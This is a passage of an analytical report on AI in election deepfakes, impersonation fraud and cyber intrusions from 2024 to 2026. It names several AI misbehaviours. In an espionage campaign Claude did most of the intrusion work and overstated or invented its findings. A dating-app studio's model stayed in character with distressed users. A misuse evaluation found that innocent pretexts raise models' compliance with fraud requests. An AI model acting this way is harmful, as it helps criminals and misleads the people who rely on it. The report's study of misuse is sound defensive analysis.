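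The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks, acted on several of these components. In February 2024 it ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the law on robocalls, which generally requires callers to get consent, though news reports described the ruling as a ban on AI voices. The law already covered prerecorded voices, so it would have applied to this call even if a human impersonator had recorded it. In September the FCC imposed the $6 million fine for an older offense, falsifying caller identification with intent to cause harm.

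The FCC's case against Lingo depended even less on AI. American carriers have to attach a digital label to calls showing how confident they are that the caller has the right to use the number displayed. The FCC said Lingo gave these calls the highest level of confidence without adequate checks. In August 2024 the company agreed to pay $1 million and to verify its customers more carefully, a remedy that would apply equally if an actor had recorded the calls.

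New Hampshire charged Kramer, who had admitted arranging the calls, with felony voter suppression and with impersonating a candidate. He said he had wanted to warn the country about AI. His lawyers argued that the primary was only a straw poll because the national Democratic Party had not sanctioned it. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him of every charge that went to trial. The state failed to convict the person who planned the scheme, but the federal regulator could still change the behaviour of a company that any similar scheme would need.

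Regulators had good leverage here because phone calls pass through licensed carriers. A fake posted on a social network doesn't, so there would be fewer steps besides the voice cloning that anyone could try to block.

### What the counts could have missed

All the databases are incomplete. WIRED called its own list "almost certainly an undercount". Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* explains that opaque online platforms made a comprehensive collection extremely difficult, and that several teams tracked the same subject with different methods and resources. The German Marshall Fund's list, for example, had 133 entries, while WIRED's had 78. The databases will tend to miss more cases in countries with few journalists or low internet use.

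A tracker's start date also affects which cases it counts. According to its methodology for *Spitting Images*, the German Marshall Fund began its tracker in September 2023, about a month before Slovakia's parliamentary election. Shortly before that vote, audio clips spread in which the leader of a liberal party seemed to discuss rigging it. The party then lost unexpectedly. Nobody has established whether the clips affected the result, but this is the most worrying election deepfake in the Munich Security Conference's review. A database restricted to elections in 2024 leaves it out.

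A more basic problem is that these lists include only fakes that someone recognised. WIRED required high certainty, which kept out mistakes but would also have excluded any fake good enough to leave experts unsure. Automatic detectors are a weak safeguard because they perform poorly on unfamiliar material, and chatbots are no better. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026 and found that most could not identify AI-generated media, even media they had made themselves.

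Mislabelled AI fakes are unlikely to account for the seven-to-one ratio of cheap fakes to AI fakes. In a catalogue of 800 falsehoods, 44% is about 350 and 6% is about 50, so around 150 of the supposed cheap fakes would have to be AI fakes for the two groups to be equal. That is unlikely because fact-checkers often expose a picture taken out of context by finding the original. Fakes that nobody questioned are harder to rule out. The project's *Misinformation Dashboard* (2024) relied partly on fact-checking organisations, so a fake they missed could easily be missing from the count.

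The counts also give a video with fifty views the same weight as a claim repeated at rallies for months. PolitiFact noted in its review that Donald Trump spread the false claim that Democrats were bringing in immigrants to vote mostly through speeches, interviews and posts, and didn't need synthetic media to do it. Weighting the data by audience might therefore make AI look even less important, though nobody has published the figures needed to check this.

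Some harm came from people dismissing real evidence as fake. Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a large Harris crowd was AI-generated. An Indian candidate claimed that a recording of him criticising his own party was a deepfake, but independent fact-checkers found it authentic. Real evidence is easier to deny when people expect fakes, an advantage researchers call the "liar's dividend". The News Literacy Project thought the resulting loss of trust had done more damage than the AI fakes themselves. None of the ratios measures this loss, and a safeguard on an image generator would do little to prevent it.

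### Why the flood did not come

Kapoor and Narayanan attribute the low numbers to the demand for misinformation. People accept and share falsehoods that fit what they already believe, so a crude fake is enough for a sympathetic audience, and even a perfect fake will rarely persuade a hostile audience. More fakes only compete for the same attention. They had earlier argued that the bottleneck in influence campaigns is distribution, which AI does not make cheaper. In this report's terms, AI improved a step that was already easy. Kapoor and Narayanan add that their argument best fits close, polarised races, where both parties already reach most voters.

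Research on persuasion gives this some support. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) cites an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. If professionals with large budgets struggle to change votes, forgers probably will too. Still, an average over ordinary campaign messages may be a poor guide to the effect of a fake scandal released two days before a vote, which is what people feared after Slovakia.

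Precautions may also have helped. Meta rejected 590,000 requests to create images of the main American candidates in the month before the election, and sixteen states passed laws on AI in campaigns. A low count can mean that the threat was exaggerated or that the defences worked, and the totals alone don't show which. The many fakes made without AI suggest that such defences have limits, because people who could not or did not want to use AI had plenty of other ways to mislead.

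Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Propaganda*, dispute the explanations that rest on quality, cost and distribution. They argue that many people could have made and spread deceptive deepfakes but had reasons not to. They interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India, including fact-checkers, journalists and officials in both places, and consultants and influencers who make political content in India. The Indian creators mostly wanted to persuade. Because a deceptive attack could bring legal trouble or damage their reputation, they often made their use of AI obvious or used it to flatter their own candidate.

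Daepp and colleagues also found that the word "deepfake" had shaped what defenders prepared for. Fact-checkers and officials expected deceptive attacks on candidates but saw relatively few. Propagandists were using AI to translate messages, tailor them to narrow audiences, and reword them so that copies looked like many people's independent opinions. Daepp and colleagues consider these gains in efficiency the main risk. They answer Kapoor and Narayanan's cost estimates, since the price of one fake video is irrelevant to a campaign whose advantage is volume and variety.

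Interviews can show how people work and what they worry about, but not how common each practice is. Creators may also have been reluctant to describe illegal work. The team interviewed no creators in Taiwan, where much of the concern was about foreign propaganda, and fear of domestic courts or of losing a client would not restrain a foreign intelligence service.

If demand was the constraint, better models should have made little difference by the next election, because voters' loyalties and appetite for agreeable falsehoods change slowly. Professional caution, the other possible constraint, can disappear in a single campaign season once rivals abandon it. The Munich Security Conference warned in 2024 that campaigns might drop their restraint as AI content became normal.

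### The 2026 midterms

American campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterm elections, more than 3,000 times the amount in the 2024 cycle, according to Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. That implies they spent roughly $60,000 at most in the 2024 cycle. Groups affiliated with the Republican Party produced 90% of the 2026 ads.

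By mid-October the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found more than 220 ads containing AI-generated material. Most did not disclose it to viewers, according to Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026). *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (2026), by Solender of the news site Axios, describes attack ads featuring defaced Bibles, upscale dinners and a board game with a "Death to America" card.

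Campaigns paid heavily to show these ads, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI has no useful role in political persuasion. The spending fits better with the view that caution had held campaigns back. But it also supports Kapoor and Narayanan's point about distribution, because even if a model can produce a scene for a few dollars, campaigns still have to buy an audience for it. *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads* (Franz and Ridout, 2026) gives figures that work out at about $470,000 per ad.

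It is unclear whether better video models have changed the ratio of cheap fakes to AI fakes. There appears to be no 2026 equivalent of the News Literacy Project's catalogue, and the advertising figures cannot replace it. They cover paid messages from political groups, while the 2024 catalogue covered viral falsehoods from anyone, and an AI-generated ad may be satirical or plainly artificial. Still, the enormous rise in those figures means that the old seven-to-one ratio cannot safely be applied to 2026. EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026) reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, had recorded 432 appearances of 32 false midterm claims by 26 October, but NewsGuard did not say in its tracker that all of them were AI-made.

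Campaigns continued to distort the facts in ordinary ways. *Common Themes in the 2026 Midterms* (Robertson, Farley and Cuno-Booth, 2026) reviewed the campaign's false and misleading claims for FactCheck.org. A summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) lists misleading accounts of how candidates had voted on releasing the Jeffrey Epstein files, and of Democrats' positions on transgender issues. More than 260 ads used the phrase "sex change", and those in federal Senate races alone cost $91.5 million. A campaign can make such claims with or without AI pictures. *Anticipating Election Misinformation in the 2026 Midterms* (Brouard and Harper, 2026) found that election falsehoods tend to follow the same pattern every cycle.

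Ahmed describes an operation that came to light that October. OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write articles in their names. The operatives tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world, and some legitimate outlets published them. A count of deepfake videos would have missed this operation, because it combined a text model, invented identities and the trust of real editors, whose outlets supplied the audience.

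## Impersonation fraud: synthetic faces and voices among ordinary tools

Like the Iranian operatives, who needed editors to believe in reporters who did not exist, criminals who commit impersonation fraud need their victims to trust a false identity. They also have to get money out of the victim's account and keep it. In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, sent criminals HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) after a video meeting with what looked like senior colleagues. The theft is one of the best-known cases of deepfake fraud, but the fake meeting was only one step in it.

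### The Arup theft

Police described the case in February 2024 without naming the company. They said the employee had been the only real person in the meeting, according to Hong Kong's public broadcaster, RTHK (2024). Baron Chan, the officer who briefed reporters, believed the fraudster had downloaded videos in advance and used AI to add fake voices. This was an inference, since police had not arrested anyone, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024). In May, Arup confirmed that "fake voices and images were used" and that its internal systems were intact, according to Prakash's *A deepfake 'CFO' tricked the British design firm* (2024).

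The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a June 2024 written answer to a legislator, gives the fullest official account. By then police believed the whole meeting was a recording made from public clips of the executive, and that the employee and the fraudster never interacted in it. The fraudster ended the meeting on a pretext and sent further payment instructions by instant message.

| Step | What police, the government or Arup confirmed | What comes only from press reports |
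|---|---|---|
| First message | An email in the name of the UK-based chief financial officer, about confidential transactions | The employee was suspicious at first |
| Video call | Fake voices and images, which police believe were pre-recorded | Four to six other people seemed to attend |
| Payment approval | The employee authorised 15 transfers | The transfers took about a week |
| Receiving accounts | Five local bank accounts | |

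The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million* cites officers who said the criminals had also used one-to-one video calls to win over Hong Kong staff. This is hard to reconcile with the government's later account unless those calls were also recordings. The figure of four to six participants comes from The Standard's *200m lost following CFO's order in meeting*.

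If the employee did doubt the email, the video meeting was very important, because it seems to have overcome those doubts. But nobody needed to recognise a deepfake to stop the theft. The employee discovered the fraud by speaking to head office, and the same conversation before the first transfer, through a phone number the company already had, would have prevented the loss. Police recommended this kind of check. They also suggested asking questions during video meetings, which should expose a recording but might not expose a live impersonator.

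Better network security would not have prevented the theft. Rob Greig, Arup's chief information officer, called it "technology-enhanced social engineering" in the World Economic Forum's *'This happens more frequently than people realize'* (2025), because the criminals had deceived a person rather than broken into a system.

Requiring a second employee to approve large payments can fail to stop impersonation fraud, as a case in Singapore shows. In April 2026 the chief executive of a company there took a WhatsApp call from someone posing as the group's chairman, who told him to take charge of an acquisition. The chief executive then told his chief financial officer to arrange the money, and the company transferred US$36.3 million within days, according to police facts reproduced by Caproasia. Two senior people took part, but the second was following a genuine order from the first, so someone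 needed to call the real chairman to check the request.

Banks and police can sometimes recover money after it has been transferred. In July 2024 a commodity firm in Singapore paid US$42.3 million, far more than Arup lost, to criminals who had emailed it from an address one letter different from a real supplier's. The firm reported the fraud four days after the transfer, and investigators got back more than US$40 million, according to the Singapore Police Force's *International Cooperation Leading To The Biggest Recovery Of Over Usd 40 Million* (2024).

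Recovering the money depends on reaching the receiving accounts before criminals empty them. Fraud groups therefore need "mule" accounts, which other people open or lend to them. In June 2026 Hong Kong police arrested 69 people on suspicion of laundering HK$200 million from investment scams through such accounts (Yu, 2026, *Hong Kong police arrest 69 over laundering HK$200m from cross-border fraud*). The sum matches Arup's loss, but nothing connects the two cases. Arup's attackers were still unidentified in late 2025, according to the University of Hawaii–West Oahu's *Arup Deekfake Scam Forensic Analysis*.

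### Scam centres and false employees

Much organised fraud relies on large numbers of workers. In parts of Southeast Asia, criminal groups run compounds known as scam centres, where people message strangers for weeks to win their trust and then take their savings. Many of the workers are victims themselves. The United Nations human rights office estimated in 2023 that criminals might be holding at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia and forcing them to run online scams.

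These are rough estimates of a hidden population. *Govt follows up on scam farm cases* (2025) gives a count of individual cases from Hong Kong, whose government received 28 reports between 2023 and January 2025 of residents allegedly unable to leave Southeast Asian countries. Nineteen had returned, and officials believed eight of the other nine were in Myanmar and one was in Cambodia. Language models can write these workers' messages, so the models could reduce the need for captives or let each captive deceive more people.

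In a different scheme, North Korean workers use false identities to get remote technology jobs at foreign companies, and their salaries help fund the state's weapons programmes. The US case against Christina Chapman revealed several of the scheme's ordinary components. Chapman, an Arizona woman sentenced in July 2025 to eight and a half years in prison, kept employers' laptops at her home so that workers overseas appeared to be in the United States. According to the Justice Department, her operation used 68 stolen identities, deceived 309 American businesses and brought in more than $17 million. It began in 2020, two years before the release of ChatGPT.

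Impersonators later began using language models for another part of the work. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes North Korean operatives who used the company's Claude models to invent work histories, prepare for interviews, write code and understand messages from colleagues. Building the visible parts of websites and apps made up 61% of the activity, other programming 26%, interview preparation 10%, and work on servers and databases 3%. About 80% of the use appeared to come from people who already had jobs.

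Here the model may well have eased the main constraint. North Korea used to train these workers for years, and Anthropic (2025) argues that the country's capacity to train them was a major bottleneck that AI has removed. The company inferred from the operatives' requests that they could not write basic code or communicate professionally in English without help. That is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it because the published examples are simulated. Nobody has measured how these workers compare with the earlier, trained ones either. If Anthropic is right, the scheme is probably now limited by the supply of usable identities and of people willing to host laptops.

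### Fake dating apps and other cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes in unusual detail how one deceptive business divided its work. A studio in China built more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. During two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found over 4,700 invented personas on the apps, and these personas had chatted with at least 25,000 people.

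| Component | Its part in the business |
|---|---|
| Claude | Helped build the apps and wrote the personas' messages, about 2.36 million in two weeks |
| A smaller model from another company | Suggested replies for paid workers, rated faces and screened photos and voices |
| An image-editing model | Made profile pictures |
| Paid workers | Made live video calls and followed users on social media |
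| App stores and payment services | Brought the apps to customers and collected their money |
| Resellers of AI access | Helped the studio get around Anthropic's regional restrictions |

Users saw roughly three AI personas for every real person. They paid for in-app coins to keep matching and chatting, so the studio could make money from conversation alone. The studio paid its workers for each message, video call and social media follow. The workers' main job was to reassure users who had begun to doubt that their matches were real.

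Claude was clearly important here, since few businesses could pay people to write 2.36 million messages in two weeks. But the messages alone did not look like fraud. The studio's instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-play or companionship app, and the payments and false advertising were not visible in the conversations. In a small number of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, including some where users had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, the model's reasoning identified the harm, but the model stayed in character. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with Apple, Google and the other AI developers, which could act on components Anthropic did not control.

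Two other cases involved less conversation. A Russian-speaking group opened accounts in bulk on financial exchanges and online marketplaces, using commercial services that defeat anti-bot checks. It also lured people to imitation identity-check pages. The victims completed a genuine check, and the group captured their documents and verified session, so it needed no synthetic face. Anthropic does not specify which parts of this work Claude performed.

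A separate Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group impersonated a product by selling cheap access to "Claude" and passing customers' requests to a different model. The group also stole the customers' Anthropic login details for resale.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new, and it can see only what happens on its own service. The cases are good evidence of how such operations work, but not of how common they are.

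### A test that follows a fraud through several stages

In many safety tests, evaluators ask a model one openly harmful question, such as how to make a fake identity document, and record whether it refuses. The dating apps show what such a test can miss. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer format tried by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

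The researchers began with romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of a chief executive. They used UK fraud law and records of real incidents to divide each crime into six stages: planning, researching the target, creating false material, engaging the victim, avoiding detection and expanding the operation. Police and policy specialists checked the scenarios and helped write the marking criteria. Each scenario had versions for a lone criminal without technical skills, a lone criminal with them, and an organised group.

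Each conversation had twelve fixed questions, two for each stage. In one version, the user stated a criminal purpose. In the other, the user asked for the same information under an innocent pretext, such as preparing a talk on security. The team ran these conversations with fourteen models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral, Meta and xAI, producing 20,088 graded responses. Two of the models were "uncensored", which means they were open-weight models retrained to remove their safeguards.

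Another language model scored the responses from 1 to 6 on two scales. *Actionability* measured whether a response contained material a criminal could use, with 4 meaning ready for immediate use. *Information access* measured whether it offered more than a web search. On both scales, a score of 1 meant a refusal or no answer, and 2 meant generic information.

Most responses were of little use to a criminal. For actionability, 88.5% scored 1 or 2 and 5.6% scored 4 or more, while 67.5% scored 1 or 2 for information access. The innocent pretext raised the average score by 0.86 points for actionability and 1.20 for information access. The difference was largest for identity theft, where models almost always refused an openly criminal request but were much more willing to help with supposed security research. A test that asked only one openly criminal question would have missed that willingness.

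The uncensored models produced ready-to-use material much more often, in 22.5% of responses. One of them, a version of Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B, had the highest predicted actionability score under the innocent pretext, at 3.26. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at 1.45. Claude is the more capable model, so these scores mostly reflect willingness to help. The overall average is less reassuring than it looks because a criminal can choose whichever model helps most.

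Mai and colleagues used only simple methods of getting around safeguards, and their questions were fixed, whereas a real user would adapt to a model's answers. They also relied on experts' judgement of what a web search would provide instead of measuring it, so their results do not directly measure uplift. The newest models they tested date from 2025, and much stronger ones have since appeared.

The test covers only text. It can show whether a model will help plan the impersonation of a chief executive, but not whether a cloned voice would convince an accountant or whether a bank would stop the transfer. It also treats the model as an adviser to the criminal, whereas in the dating apps Claude talked to the victims.

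### Could live fakes become the decisive tool?

So far, criminals have often managed without a convincing live fake. That may be because live fakes were difficult to make, and if so, better technology could enable frauds that currently fail. Arup's attackers seem to have used a recording and left the meeting before anyone could question them. The dating-app studio had software for almost everything else but still paid people to appear on live video. That spending is good evidence of a bottleneck, which a cheap, reliable live fake would remove.

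After the theft, Greig made a live deepfake of himself in about 45 minutes with free software, though he did not find it very convincing. Criminals have since run more elaborate scams. In 2026 a victim in Singapore attended an online meeting with fake diplomats and supposed representatives of the investment company BlackRock. The meeting ended with a deepfake video of the prime minister acknowledging the victim's attendance. The victim then transferred S$4.9 million, Fintech News Singapore reports.

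The fake chairman's WhatsApp call that same spring cost a company more than nine times as much, S$46.5 million according to Mothership's *Scammers tricked S'pore-based firm CEO into authorising S$46.5 million transfer* (2026). Two cases cannot establish which method works better, but they do show that a very large theft does not require an elaborate video.

Broader figures also show little sign of a wave of deepfake fraud. The Hong Kong government recorded three fraud cases involving deepfakes from January to November 2024. Police data in the government's October 2025 answer, *LCQ9*, imply about 19,900 fraud cases of all kinds in the first half of 2024 alone. Fraud cases fell by 2.9% in 2025, the first drop since 2019, although losses still came to HK$8.1 billion, according to *HK Police reports drop in scam cases* (2026). Online shopping scams made up nearly 30% of cases and increased partly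 because of fake concert tickets.

These numbers cannot rule out the objection. Like the election databases, official counts of deepfake fraud miss fakes that nobody recognised, such as a cloned voice on the telephone. Total fraud can also fall while AI-assisted fraud rises. Even rare cases can be costly, and Arup's loss alone equals about 2.5% of what Hong Kong's fraud victims lost in 2025. The University of Hawaii–West Oahu's analysis quotes a projection of $40 billion in losses from AI fraud by 2027, but a forecast cannot make up for cases missing from the records.

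Better live fakes will probably affect some crimes more than others. They could matter most in romance scams and remote job interviews, where a live video call is often the main proof that a person is real. Investment scams may change less, because criminals still need a way to collect the money. News On Japan's *AI Celebrity Deepfake Scam Suspects Arrested* reports that in July 2026 police in Tokyo arrested two people suspected of collecting 17 million yen in cash from a woman in her eighties who had seen deepfake videos of celebrities endorsing an investment. For company payments, calling a known number to confirm the request should work even against a perfect fake, provided that staff still make the call when the person on the screen is telling them to hurry.

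## AI-run intrusions built from public hacking tools, 2025 to 2026

Breaking into a network, which the criminals who robbed Arup did not have to do, usually involves a series of stages that security analysts call the *kill chain*. Intruders scout the target, find a weakness, get inside, collect passwords, move from machine to machine and take what they came for. The term comes from military planning, and defenders find it useful because stopping an intrusion at any one stage defeats it. Until recently, people had to carry out or closely direct the work at every stage. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group of spies had handed most of that work to Claude, which largely used security tools that anyone can download.

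### The campaign Anthropic reported in 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company named GTG-1002 and attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's monitoring detected the sustained activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days, the company banned the accounts it found and notified affected organisations. The intruders targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful of successful intrusions".

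Some news coverage confused targets with victims. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opens by saying that the group used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations. The rest of the article is more careful, and it includes an interview with Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, who gave details missing from the company's report.

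| Component | Its part in the campaign |
|---|---|
| People | Built the connecting software, chose the targets, checked Claude's findings and approved the most important steps |
| Claude | Scouted networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote and tested attack code, sorted stolen data and kept records |
| Connecting software | Divided the work among several copies of Claude, linked them to other programs and kept track of progress |
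| Public security tools | Scanned networks, tested databases, cracked passwords and analysed program files |
| Other teams | Apparently took over access to some networks after the first intrusion |

An agent framework linked Claude to the other programs. Most of these were standard tools for penetration testing, in which companies pay specialists to try to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. The group used little custom malware. Claude wrote attack code for at least one specific weakness, but the weakness was of a well-known type. According to Anthropic, the group's own programming focused on "integration rather than novel capabilities".

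Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical, or hands-on, work in the intrusions, based on the pace, volume and pattern of activity. At the peak, the system made several requests a second, far more than a person could type, which is good evidence that people were not giving the commands one by one. But tasks differ in importance, and choosing which company to attack may matter more than a thousand routine scans.

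People still approved the move from scouting to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take. In one example from the report, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and the person spent five to twenty minutes.

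Klein told CyberScoop that the same work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people. He said the group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday, which he offered as evidence of where the hackers were. These habits also suggest how much the campaign still depended on its staff, since software could have kept running through the weekend.

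The operation needed people partly because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It produced passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. Someone had to check each result before the next stage could rely on it. Anthropic calls these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The main constraint was probably building the framework, rather than Claude's errors. Klein said that this was the hardest part and that people had to do it. If he is right, GTG-1002 depended on a group with enough skill and money to build a framework, and its methods would spread quickly once somebody gave a similar one away.

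### The critics and what happened later

Security researchers disagreed about the report. Heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes one, Daniel Card, calling the report "a marketing stunt". Anthropic benefits from stories about how capable Claude is, and the report ends by recommending AI for defence. But Anthropic was also telling customers and governments that spies had used its product to break into other organisations, so it probably didn't invent the story.

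Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no "indicators of compromise", which are traces, such as network addresses, that other organisations can use to check whether the same intruders have entered their systems. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared them privately. Beaumont was right that this left the public unable to verify much. MITRE, an American nonprofit, lists the campaign in its catalogue of attacks, but the entry does not help with verification because nearly every line cites the same reference. Anthropic's next major report, in September 2026, included indicators for several groups.

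Beaumont also objected that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf" and that defenders already had ways to detect them. This objection has held up well, but the campaign still matters. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and New York University, said that the attacks themselves were trivial and that the frightening part was how much of the coordination the AI did. A familiar attack can do more damage if a small group can run it against thirty organisations at once.

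In 2026, government agencies and companies other than Anthropic reported intrusions in which AI agents did much of the work. These reports do not confirm the figure of 80 to 90% for GTG-1002, but attackers can clearly run intrusions this way. The reports are strong evidence against Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, who had doubted Anthropic's central claim. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reported that he refused to believe attackers could get models to "jump through hoops that nobody else can".

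Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor at the University of St. Gallen, accepted that Claude had carried out much of the work but thought "a hybrid model" was a better description. She added that existing frameworks and scripts could have achieved similar efficiency. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, asked which tasks AI had accelerated and which standard tools could have done anyway.

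That question is about marginal risk, and nobody has answered it for GTG-1002. Answering it properly would require comparing similar operators with and without Claude. The closest substitute is Klein's estimate of ten people, which is one employee's judgement.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, was puzzled that a Chinese state group would use a closely monitored American model, and suggested that the group wanted attention. Anthropic's later cases suggest that the reason may have been more ordinary. Criminals, activists and Russian-linked spies also used Claude, and most of them had no obvious reason to want Anthropic to catch them.

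### Ready-made frameworks

By September 2026, attackers no longer had to build their own frameworks. Anthropic reported that month that GTG-1002's way of working had "proliferated across every class of actors we investigated". PentAGI and similar public frameworks, which anyone could download for free, reproduced much of GTG-1002's software, the part of the operation that Klein had called the hardest. Several of the new operations ran on these frameworks or on modified versions of them.

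The report also found the risk from AI "more pronounced across the cyber kill chain", where AI lets attackers work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources. Anthropic writes that many commentators focus instead on AI that develops *exploits*, programs that take advantage of a software flaw. It agrees that exploit development is dangerous.

The cyber cases in the report run from December 2025 to August 2026. Five of them show the range of people involved.

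| Group | Who was behind it | Reach | What AI agents did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-50014 | Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | About 200 customers of one software provider, reached through a single breach | Nearly all the work in one theft of login data from more than 40 corporate networks, in about 34 hours |
| GTG-50020 | A Russian-speaking criminal operation | About 30 AI companies attacked in four days | Scouted targets, tried attacks and retested the results |
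| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking political activist | 42 targets, with access to at least 14 | Scouted targets, reviewed code and helped build a search engine for stolen personal data |
| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking operators, including two undergraduates | About 50 organisations targeted | Searched for software flaws and collected information while the operators were away |
| GTG-20006 | Spies linked to Russia | More than 20 organisations targeted | Ran phishing, helped steal data and rebuilt malware that security products had detected |

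Intruders usually got in by ordinary means: stolen passwords, outdated software, exposed services and deceptive emails. One ShinyHunters affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and access keys that developers had left in the code. A program can do that search without AI, so Easterly's question applies here too. AI probably mattered more once a key worked and the intruder faced an unfamiliar company's systems. An agent could work out how the systems were arranged, write the necessary programs and try again when something failed. Anthropic says that the operators often did not understand the systems they were stealing from.

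Attackers also began stealing access to AI. The activist ran a campaign for a month entirely on other people's access keys. Attackers can sell a stolen key, or use it so that someone else pays for the computing and their activity looks like a legitimate customer's. Google found that underground prices for compromised AI accounts had more than doubled in 2026, according to The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*. Criminals evidently value stolen access, although they can instead download a capable model and run it themselves.

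Anthropic found no cyberattacks that used Fable or Mythos, its most capable classes of model. The attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The only misuse of Fable or Mythos in the report was a case of illicit distillation, which means training another model on Claude's outputs.

Anthropic credits the safeguards on the stronger models. But Mythos Preview came out only in April, partway through the period, and the company can report only the misuse it detects. The finding is more informative about the weaker models, which one activist used to get into at least 14 organisations and a criminal group used to take more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider. An assessor who considered only the strongest model would have overlooked the ones these attackers used.

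More autonomous operations did not always do more harm. In several of the most serious intrusions in the report, a person directed every step. People also still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them.

### The British warning and the attack on the European Commission

Anthropic sees only the use of its own models, so reports from other organisations are an important check. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. In it the agency described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, an article for the cybersecurity news site The Record.

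The NCSC attributed the lower cost of these attacks largely to widely available agent frameworks, used with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell unauthorised access to commercial models. Programmers originally wrote the frameworks for authorised security testing. The agency said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and judged that the agents' tools gave attackers no new capability.

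Compared with people working without such frameworks, the agents were faster, searched more thoroughly, learned immediately from failure and cost little to run in large numbers. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that some attacks caused downtime and others gave intruders a foothold inside a network.

The rise in attacks is very recent. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) said that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had observed a comparable increase in attacks. In early November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) said experts were still waiting for one. Three weeks later, the NCSC said the increase had begun in September. Incident reports take time to accumulate, which could explain the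 difference, but a few months of reports can't establish a long-term trend.

The count may also overrepresent attacks that are easy to detect. The NCSC describes the frameworks' activity as noisy, which makes it easy to spot. Investigators are therefore more likely to recognise an attack by a clumsy agent than one by a careful intruder who used a model only to write code. That bias would make AI-assisted attacks look less sophisticated than they are.

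The best-known victim is the European Commission. It first saw signs of an attack on 22 October, and a spokesman confirmed on 19 November that the attackers had used AI tools, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (2026). The Commission did not name the tool, but Politico reported that investigators had identified it as ARTEX, a public framework that appeared in July and uses commercial AI models to find and exploit weaknesses.

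The attack reportedly disrupted payroll, leave requests and other staff services for more than ten days (Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*). The Commission took several services offline as a precaution, which may have caused some of the disruption. It found no evidence of a breach affecting its staff in general and knew of no ransom demand.

The attack was the third cyber incident the Commission had disclosed in 2026, after one in January involving another company's software and one in March involving its cloud systems. Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026) describes it as the first attack with an AI tool that the EU had reported. The Commission was therefore already vulnerable to attacks with no reported use of AI. ARTEX may have made such attacks easier to launch, but investigators have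 not published enough to show whether this one depended on it.

The FBI had warned a week earlier that criminals and states were using ARTEX against government agencies and dozens of critical sectors. Some of the intruders went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Anthropic reports a similar time for one ShinyHunters intrusion, in which the attacker used a developer's stolen key to gain full control of a company's cloud systems. These times are alarming for defenders, who have only a few hours to notice and respond. But without matching figures for human crews attacking the same systems, they are limited evidence of uplift.

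### Google's changing account

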